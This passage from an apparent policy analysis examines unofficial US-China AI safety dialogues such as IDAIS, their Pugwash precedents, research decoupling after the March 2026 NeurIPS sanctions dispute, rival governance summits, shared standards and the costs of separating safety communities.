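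A glossary helps governments only if officials use it, and there is no public sign that they have. In September 2026 Washington and Beijing called the same technology by different names and left "incident" undefined. No glossary would have changed the names, which were a political choice, but the two teams could draft a definition of "incident". Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, cite earlier research suggesting that a shared glossary helped American and Chinese experts cooperate on nuclear security.

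### Personal contacts

Experts who have met may find it easier to call one another in a crisis, and one of them may later take a government job. The clearest evidence that these contacts help would be a case in which someone used one to clear up a dangerous misunderstanding. No public account describes such a case during the AI incidents of 2026.

The Cold War offers better evidence that contacts can outlast official hostility. In 1960, China stopped sending scientists to the Pugwash conferences, a series of East-West meetings on nuclear weapons, and it did not return until 1985. The physicist Zhou Peiyuan, who had attended the first conference, stayed in touch with foreign colleagues throughout and acted as an intermediary for some of their initiatives.

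### Proposals that governments can disown

Participants in unofficial meetings don't speak for their governments, so both governments can deny any part in an idea that goes badly. R. David Edelman, who has taken part in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue for seven years, calls this "total deniability". To show that an idea passed from an unofficial meeting to governments, a historian would need to find it in the meeting's records before it appeared in official records, and ideally a memo connecting the two.

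The closest AI example is the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. Before the Geneva talks, Brookings reported that the dialogue's participants agreed humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi affirmed almost the same thing in Lima that November. But the United States had already adopted this rule for its own forces in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, so the dialogue isn't needed to explain the American position. It might help explain why China agreed, but any records that could show whether it did are in Beijing.

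Deniability also makes success look more common than it is, because outsiders hear about ideas that presidents later adopt but not about those that were never adopted.

### What Pugwash changed

In 1955 Albert Einstein, Bertrand Russell and other intellectuals called on scientists to meet and help prevent nuclear war. Twenty-two scientists, four of them Soviet, met in July 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash. The organisation that grew out of the meeting shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize. Gardels credits it with influencing several arms control treaties and presents IDAIS as a similar effort.

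Historians are more careful about crediting the Pugwash conferences with results. *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020) brings together research from archives in several countries. In its closing commentary, the political scientist Matthew Evangelista finds many of the chapters "curiously devoid" of discussion about Pugwash's effect on war and peace.

Evangelista had earlier made a detailed case for its influence on the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles. Rani examined that case step by step in a 2022 study on the Effective Altruism Forum. American scientists had concluded that missile defences were dangerous because a country facing them would build more missiles to overwhelm them. They had also concluded that each side would be tempted to strike first in a crisis, because its defences would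 then have to stop only a weakened retaliation.

The head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was deeply sceptical of this argument in January 1964. Later that year, after further informal meetings with Americans, he was more sympathetic. Two American scientists who met him before and after credited those meetings with the change.

Rani finds strong evidence that such contact changed scientists' minds, but much weaker evidence that the scientists changed Soviet policy. The scientists had access to Soviet leaders, but few records show what they said. The leaders also wanted an arms control agreement for other reasons and may have decided that missile defences would not work. Rani considers it about equally likely that the scientists' argument was crucial and that the leaders would have agreed without it. The meetings do not seem to have produced the idea, since the Americans already had it.

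Even if Pugwash did influence the treaty, the treaty came 15 years after the first conference. IDAIS is only three years old, so the absence of a treaty is weak evidence that it has failed. But scientists who expect criminals to gain state-level hacking abilities within a year need their advice to have an effect much sooner.

### Carrying advice home

After the Beijing and Shanghai meetings, IDAIS participants presented their statements to senior Chinese officials and company executives. IDAIS reports that the officials in Beijing were enthusiastic. To prove that the meetings had influence, one would have to identify a policy that officials would not have adopted without them.

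A policy that resembles a statement by experts may not have resulted from it. In early 2024, TC260, the Chinese standards committee, warned about deceptive and self-copying AI in terms much like the scientists' red lines, but it issued the warning about ten days before the scientists met in Beijing. It is also unclear why Moonshot removed hacking material from its training data in October 2026. The London participants had recommended filtering out biological knowledge six months earlier, but Moonshot could also have been responding to regulators or to the summer's incidents.

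The Venice statement's influence on policy debate is easier to trace. Singer urged Britain to raise the statement's three main proposals with China, but none of them appears in the published results of the British-Chinese dialogue that followed.

### Risks and good practice

Guest and colleagues wrote their study as a guide for organisers. One of them, Fynn Heide, co-founded the Safe AI Forum, so the study is advice from supporters, not an independent evaluation. They drew on three earlier conferences or series of meetings, handbooks of unofficial diplomacy and their own experience, and acknowledge that none of these sources fits AI perfectly.

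They expect dialogues to spread understanding of AI risks and to serve as a stepping stone to formal cooperation. They also describe three ways in which a dialogue could do harm:

- Discussing how powerful AI could become may make participants keener to build it.
- Safety-minded participants may lose influence at home if critics accuse them of helping an adversary or conducting foreign policy without permission.
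- Participants may reveal how to make models more capable. Guest and colleagues consider the added danger small, because researchers who want to share such knowledge can already publish it.

Much of their advice is about trust. They recommend keeping individual remarks confidential, inviting people from third countries and publishing a summary. They also recommend making sure participants know how little influence some of the others have, so that nobody blames a scientist whose employer does the opposite of what the scientist recommended.

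Funding can affect trust too. Pugwash lost credibility in the United States because much of its early money came from Cyrus Eaton, a businessman whom critics considered too friendly to communism. Guest and colleagues suggest meeting on neutral ground, such as Singapore or Switzerland. IDAIS has met in Britain, Italy and China, but never in the United States.

### The same few people

IDAIS publishes a list of 47 signatories, mostly from its first three meetings. Twenty of them signed more than one statement, and 11 signed all of the first three. Two of the leading signatories, Bengio and Xue Lan, also helped to organise the Singapore Consensus. Because the groups overlap, their statements are weaker evidence of broad scientific agreement than the number of statements suggests. Guest and colleagues also advise organisers to choose people who want to improve AI safety, which makes agreement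 more likely.

However, 14 of the 33 people on the list who signed in Venice had not signed before, so the group is not closed. Some repetition is also useful. For example, the head of the Soviet delegation changed his view only after several meetings. The objection is a good reason not to treat the statements as a survey of scientists, but it does little to justify stopping the meetings.

### Ties to the Chinese state

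Guest and colleagues expect Chinese participants to have closer ties to their government than American participants do, which may limit what they can say. Three leaders of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which receives government money, have signed IDAIS statements, as has Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. According to the Project Syndicate article, few Chinese experts have dared to contradict national policy since Beijing's crackdown on technology companies in 2021 and 2022.

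The Soviet government watched its Pugwash delegation too, and one participant was a KGB agent, but the delegation's head still changed his mind. American scientists also felt pressure from their government. In 1964 McGeorge Bundy, President Johnson's national security adviser, declined to arrange the usual presidential greeting to the conference. After the next conference, the physicist Bernard Feld wrote that he had taken a more "establishment" attitude than usual because he felt many people in Washington regarded the meeting as a test.

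Chinese experts with government ties are less free but more useful for carrying advice to officials. Outsiders learn most from their signatures when a statement departs from official policy. The London statement departs from Beijing's promotion of open-source AI, because the participants wanted governments to be able to delay the release of dangerous open-weight models. Yao and Zhang both signed it, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

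### Statements that bind no one

No government or company has to follow an IDAIS statement, but a voluntary statement can become binding if an institution with the power to enforce it adopts it. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, scientists recommended safety rules for experiments that combine DNA from different sources. The US National Institutes of Health adopted the recommendations and could require laboratories to follow them as a condition of funding. Most frontier AI developers are private companies that do not depend on research grants, so a regulator would have to make such recommendations binding on them.

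Some of the London requests need less enforcement than others. Persuasive advice may be enough to get governments to protect their own hospitals from AI-enabled hacking. But the request to delay open-weight models would need laws in both countries, because a company that delays a model may lose users to a foreign competitor that doesn't. It would probably also need an agreement between the two countries, which only officials can negotiate.

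## Are research and governance splitting into blocs?

Research, institutions and technical standards are splitting between the United States and China at different speeds, with standards the least divided so far. American and Chinese scientists co-write a smaller share of AI papers than they did in 2019, though they still submit to the same conferences. The two governments now each lead an AI organisation that the other has not joined.

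### Joint papers and the movement of researchers

Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications spanning 25 years and found that the American-Chinese partnership in AI peaked in 2019. She told The Wire China, a news site, that research networks are forming two clusters, one centred on each country.

The number of joint papers can rise even as their share falls. Stanford University's AI Index for 2023 found that American-Chinese collaborations on AI roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021, although they grew by only 2.1 percent in 2021, the slowest growth of the period. Chinese scientists also have many more colleagues at home than they used to, which would lower the share even if no government had interfered. In 2025, authors based in China led 40 percent of the 40,000 articles published by the Association for Computing Machinery, an American society.

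There seems to be no yearly count of joint AI safety papers, so it is unclear whether the field has followed the same trend. When Bucknall and colleagues examined American safety research, most of it had no foreign co-author, so there was little joint work to lose.

People are also moving less between China and the United States. The number of Chinese students at American universities, across all subjects, fell from about 373,000 in 2019–20 to 266,000 in 2024–25, partly because of the pandemic. But in 2020 President Trump also barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's military, and President Biden kept the rule. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States.

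The American think tank MacroPolo tracked where researchers with selected papers at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the largest machine learning conference, worked. Between 2019 and 2022, the share of these leading researchers working in the United States fell from 59 to 42 percent, while China's share rose from 11 to 28 percent. Few of those already in America seem to have left. The Carnegie Endowment followed 100 leading researchers from China who worked at American institutions in 2019, and 87 were still at such institutions in 2025. The larger change is probably among younger people who never come. A computer scientist at a leading American public university told The Wire China that it had become very hard to find any applicant from Tsinghua or Peking University.

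Fear also limits contact that the law allows. Mengye Ren of New York University said colleagues worried about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university. Scientists in the United States also told The Wire China that visa restrictions and the legacy of the China Initiative had hindered cooperation. The Justice Department ended the initiative, a programme against economic espionage, in 2022 after it had mainly targeted scholars of Chinese heritage.

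### The NeurIPS sanctions dispute

In March 2026, the California foundation that runs NeurIPS nearly shut out several large Chinese companies by mistake. Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reports that the foundation said in a handbook published on 23 March that it could not provide "services", including peer review and publication, to anyone representing a sanctioned institution.

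The handbook linked to a US Treasury search tool. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, reported that the tool covers more restrictions than the NeurIPS foundation has to follow. The foundation must refuse submissions from anyone on the Treasury's Specially Designated Nationals list, which the United States often uses against militants and drug traffickers. The tool also searches a list of companies that the Treasury links to China's military or surveillance industries. Americans may not invest in those companies but may review their papers.

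Huawei, SenseTime, Megvii, Hikvision and the chipmaker SMIC are all on the investment list. Caixin's summary puts them on the stricter list, but if that were right, NeurIPS would have excluded them in earlier years too. Chinese universities were mostly unaffected, because American restrictions on them usually come from a separate Commerce Department list that the tool doesn't search. But The Wire China reported that the ban would also have applied to the listed companies' collaborators, so a professor writing a paper with a Huawei engineer could have been excluded.

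Chinese scientific bodies reacted within days. On 25 March the China Computer Federation (CCF) asked researchers to stop reviewing for NeurIPS and to submit nothing unless the rule changed. Caixin reported that two Tencent researchers declined senior roles at the conference. *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (Tang, 2026) reported that on 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) accused the organisers of bringing "political hegemony" into academic exchange.

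CAST also announced in its *Statement* (2026) that it would no longer pay for scholars to attend NeurIPS 2026, and would spend the money on Chinese conferences or on international ones that respected Chinese scholars' rights. It would not count papers from NeurIPS 2026 as "representative achievements" in applications for projects it funds.

NeurIPS reversed the rule later the same day. It blamed a miscommunication with its legal team, apologised and limited the ban to the stricter list, as in previous years, Baptista reported for Reuters. The threat of a boycott may have sped up the correction, but the organisers could have found the error anyway.

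CAST had not restored the funding or the recognition when The Wire China reported on the dispute in April, and there is no sign that it has done so since. Its written penalty was relatively mild, because it still accepted the academic influence of NeurIPS papers that Chinese scientific societies had evaluated fairly. The informal pressure may have mattered more. A Chinese scientist who had held a senior reviewing role said many peers would not submit because they feared a NeurIPS paper would look "politically incorrect" and damage their careers. CAST and other national bodies had also asked the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how to make them more competitive.

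### Chinese participation after the dispute

Most figures on Chinese participation in 2026 cannot show whether the boycott worked, because authors had submitted their papers before it began.

| Conference | Papers due | Chinese participation |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, December 2025 | Before the dispute | Tsinghua was the most common affiliation among authors |
| ICLR, April 2026 | Before the dispute | Mainland China accounted for about 44 percent of the output of the 50 largest contributors |
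| IJCAI, August 2026 | Before the dispute | More than 4,000 submissions, over 60 percent of the total |
| NeurIPS, December 2026 | After the dispute | No split by country available |

The ICLR figure, from the South China Morning Post, is a share of the top 50 institutions' papers, not of all papers. In *NeurIPS 2026*, Sokolov and Kogan (2026) count 7,896 papers in that year's main NeurIPS programme, 49 percent more than the 5,290 that KrASIA, an Asian business news site, gives for the year before.

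That growth makes a complete boycott very unlikely. Suppose Chinese institutions wrote 40 percent of the 2025 papers, a figure invented for illustration. If they had all stayed away, everyone else would have had to go from about 3,170 papers to 7,896 in one year. But such a large increase could easily hide a partial boycott.

The organisers also invited Tie-Yan Liu, who heads the Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing, to speak in Sydney on 8 December. He is the first scholar at a mainland Chinese university or research institute to give an invited talk at the main venue, according to 网易's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026). Liu previously spent more than twenty years at Microsoft's research arm, so his career began when exchange was easier.

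Chinese researchers can submit papers to conferences abroad but may be unable to get visas to attend. IJCAI took place in Germany, where the 669 people who registered from China were the largest national group, but far fewer seem to have come. In 雷峰网's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*, the computer scientist Bo An, a deputy chair of the programme committee, largely blames strict visa officers at the consulate in Guangzhou. This obstacle had nothing to do with American sanctions. NeurIPS 2026 has spread its sessions over Sydney, Paris and Atlanta to make attendance easier, so Chinese authors can attend without an American visa, though they still need one for Australia or France.

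### Converging documents and rival summits

Researchers at the University of Cambridge found much less division in international policy documents than they had expected. Over two years they analysed 1,041 documents from bodies including the UN, the OECD (a group of mostly rich democracies), NATO, the African Union and the G20. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turobov, 2026), by the project's research lead, reports that these bodies disagree about methods but are converging on what AI governance must achieve, including accountability for automated decisions, data protection, security cooperation and help for workers.

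In an earlier part of *Pragmatic pluralism*, Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025) used a language model to sort passages from 327 documents by theme, then checked the quotations by hand. The documents came from the African Union, the G20, the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). All four groups prioritised the same ten themes, including the digital economy, education, gender equality and climate policy.

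Turobov's team calls different rules with similar results "functionally equivalent". On transparency, for example, APEC relies on officials who approve an AI system before use, while ASEAN wants people to know when AI affects a decision about them. Turobov argues that both approaches let people examine and contest decisions, so governments can cooperate without copying each other's laws.

That advice is useful, but the study compares texts and does not test whether anyone managed to contest a decision. An official's approval may not help a person who never learns that a machine refused her loan. Some rules also conflict. The African Union emphasises control over its own data, while APEC wants data to cross borders freely, so a company that followed one organisation's rules might violate the other's.

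The ten themes are also broad enough that two rivals could share all of them. None concerns tests for dangerous abilities or loss of control. Bodies such as ASEAN and the G20 usually publish only what their members can all accept, so the texts researchers see tend to leave out disagreements.

Tanner and colleagues examined the summits of summer 2026 and found a widening divide. In late June the United States hosted a meeting of Pax Silica, its supply-chain partnership. Ten new partners joined, bringing the total to 24. Three weeks later, China and 28 other countries founded WAICO. Several experts who discussed the summits in July feared that together the two initiatives would encourage governments to see AI governance as a contest between two camps.

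Pax Silica and WAICO are loose camps, and Kazakhstan belongs to both. The experts doubted that Pax Silica had much to offer without a public plan, and they called WAICO more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. They also said WAICO had few African participants, but 13 of the 37 members on a later list were African.

Turobov's team and Tanner's group can both be right, because the first studied what international bodies wrote and the second studied which organisations governments created, joined or ignored. The United States and China can both support a G20 text on data protection and still refuse to sit on a committee that the other runs. The experts in July described the political divide but also saw agreement on the main risks of AI.

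The documents in *Pragmatic pluralism* end in 2024, before Pax Silica or WAICO existed. Turobov expects the agreement to last because countries reached it separately by facing the same problems, not through negotiations that a new government could abandon. That may be true of their priorities, but agreement reached this way supports coordination much better than collaboration. Two countries can each decide to protect hospitals from AI-enabled attacks without speaking to each other, but they would have to work together to run an incident channel.

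### Standards bodies and open-weight models

Chinese and Western experts still write AI standards in the same committees. The main one belongs jointly to the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. The American national standards body runs its secretariat, China is a voting member, and the committee held its first full meeting in Beijing in 2018. In 2023 it published a standard on how organisations should manage AI, and China adopted the text as a national standard the following year. Experts also meet at the International Telecommunication Union, which held a workshop on AI testing in Geneva in July 2026.

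Members of the same committee can still disagree, and some standards were never shared. European bodies write their own standards to support the EU's AI Act, and approved the first in 2026. American companies must take account of these if they want European customers, so standards differ within the West as well as between China and the West.

The next split may be over AI agents. Participants in the July discussion thought the United States and China might set separate standards for them. The evidence so far is mixed. In 2024 Anthropic published a protocol for connecting models to outside tools and data, and Alibaba and Baidu adopted it the next year. But that protocol is mainly a convenience. Standards for proving who owns an agent, or for recording what it has done, raise questions of surveillance and liability, on which the two governments are further apart.

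Open-weight models connect engineers even when officials aren't talking. Delip Rao of the University of Pennsylvania told The Wire China that Western researchers invented the design behind today's models, while DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen changed other practices in the industry. Researchers from Qwen led one of the three best papers at NeurIPS 2025, according to AI World, which maps AI research. American companies also use Chinese open-weight models. Airbnb's chief executive said in 2025 that the company's customer service relied heavily on Qwen.

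This connection is uneven because Chinese scientists cannot examine the weights of the strongest American models, which are closed. Chinese companies may also become less open. The July participants saw commercial pressure moving them towards a mix of open and restricted releases.

Open weights keep the two countries' tools compatible, but they are a poor substitute for meetings between safety researchers, because people can download a model without any contact with its developers. An American engineer who finds a dangerous flaw in Qwen may not know whom to tell at Alibaba, or whether the company has already found it.

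### The costs of separation

Failing to share findings between two separate AI safety communities is a greater loss than duplicating work. Critics of siloing often complain about duplication, but it has some value because a second team may catch what the first one missed.

Suppose an American and a Chinese laboratory each look for serious flaws in the same kind of AI agent, and each finds 60 percent of them (the numbers are invented). If they work independently and then share their results, they will together find about 84 percent, because each flaw has a 40 percent chance of escaping each team and so a 16 percent chance of escaping both. If they share nothing, each can repair only the 60 percent it found. If they share everything from the start and use identical methods, they may both find the same 60 percent. On these assumptions, they would do best to work separately and then exchange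 results.

Incompatible ways of identifying AI agents could create security risks, beyond the money that incompatible tests cost companies. If a Chinese company's shopping agent arrived at an American retailer's website with credentials that the site could not read, the retailer would have to block it or treat it as a possible intruder. Security staff would then find it harder to spot real intruders among many harmless but unidentified agents. This is still hypothetical, because neither country has a settled system for identifying agents.

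The evidence that separation can slow warnings is better. In November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, free software that runs on servers worldwide. The company reported it to the American foundation that maintains the software, whose volunteers fixed it. China's industry ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry about the flaw.

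Chinese rules that took effect that September require companies to report flaws in their products to the ministry within two days. The rules also forbid people to share information about undisclosed flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. People could still report a flaw to Log4j's maintainers under those rules, but the punishment gave Chinese engineers a reason to tell their own government first. A similar rule for AI could delay a warning about a model used in both countries.

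The claim that siloing makes governments misjudge each other's intentions is harder to test, because governments that talk often can also misjudge each other. The fall in student numbers gives some reason for concern, because many of the people who can read technical documents in Chinese and explain them to American officials first came to the United States as students. A shortage of such people would probably appear only after several years.

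### What separation protects

The security benefits of separation depend on what is being kept apart. Restrictions on advanced chips can slow a rival's training, and tight control of model weights protects a secret that is expensive to produce. But the NeurIPS clause would have protected very little. Papers at the conference are public, so Huawei's engineers could still have read American research, while American scientists would have had less chance to read and criticise Huawei's.

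A rule excluding companies on moral grounds would be easier to defend. The US government has blacklisted Megvii, SenseTime and Hikvision over the surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. An organiser could reasonably decide not to give such companies prestige, even if their papers revealed no secrets. But NeurIPS did not claim to have made a decision about human rights, and such a decision would not justify excluding every Chinese scientist who had written a paper with an employee of one of these companies.

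In December 2024 the American and Chinese governments renewed their agreement on scientific cooperation but narrowed it to basic research, leaving out critical technologies such as AI. The new agreement keeps official cooperation going in less sensitive fields, but it excludes AI safety research along with research that could strengthen a rival.

Different rules also let governments learn from one another. China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, eleven months before the EU's transparency rules took effect. If Chinese users ignore the labels or criminals remove them easily, European regulators could avoid some of the same mistakes. Under a single worldwide rule, regulators would have had nothing to compare, and any flaw would have affected everyone.

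Regulators can learn from a foreign experiment only if they can see its results. European officials would need Chinese data on how many labels survive when people copy and edit a video, and Chinese officials would need to know how Europeans measured the same thing. Visa refusals, secret test results and scientists' fear of giving talks abroad make that exchange much harder, though separate laws don't prevent it.
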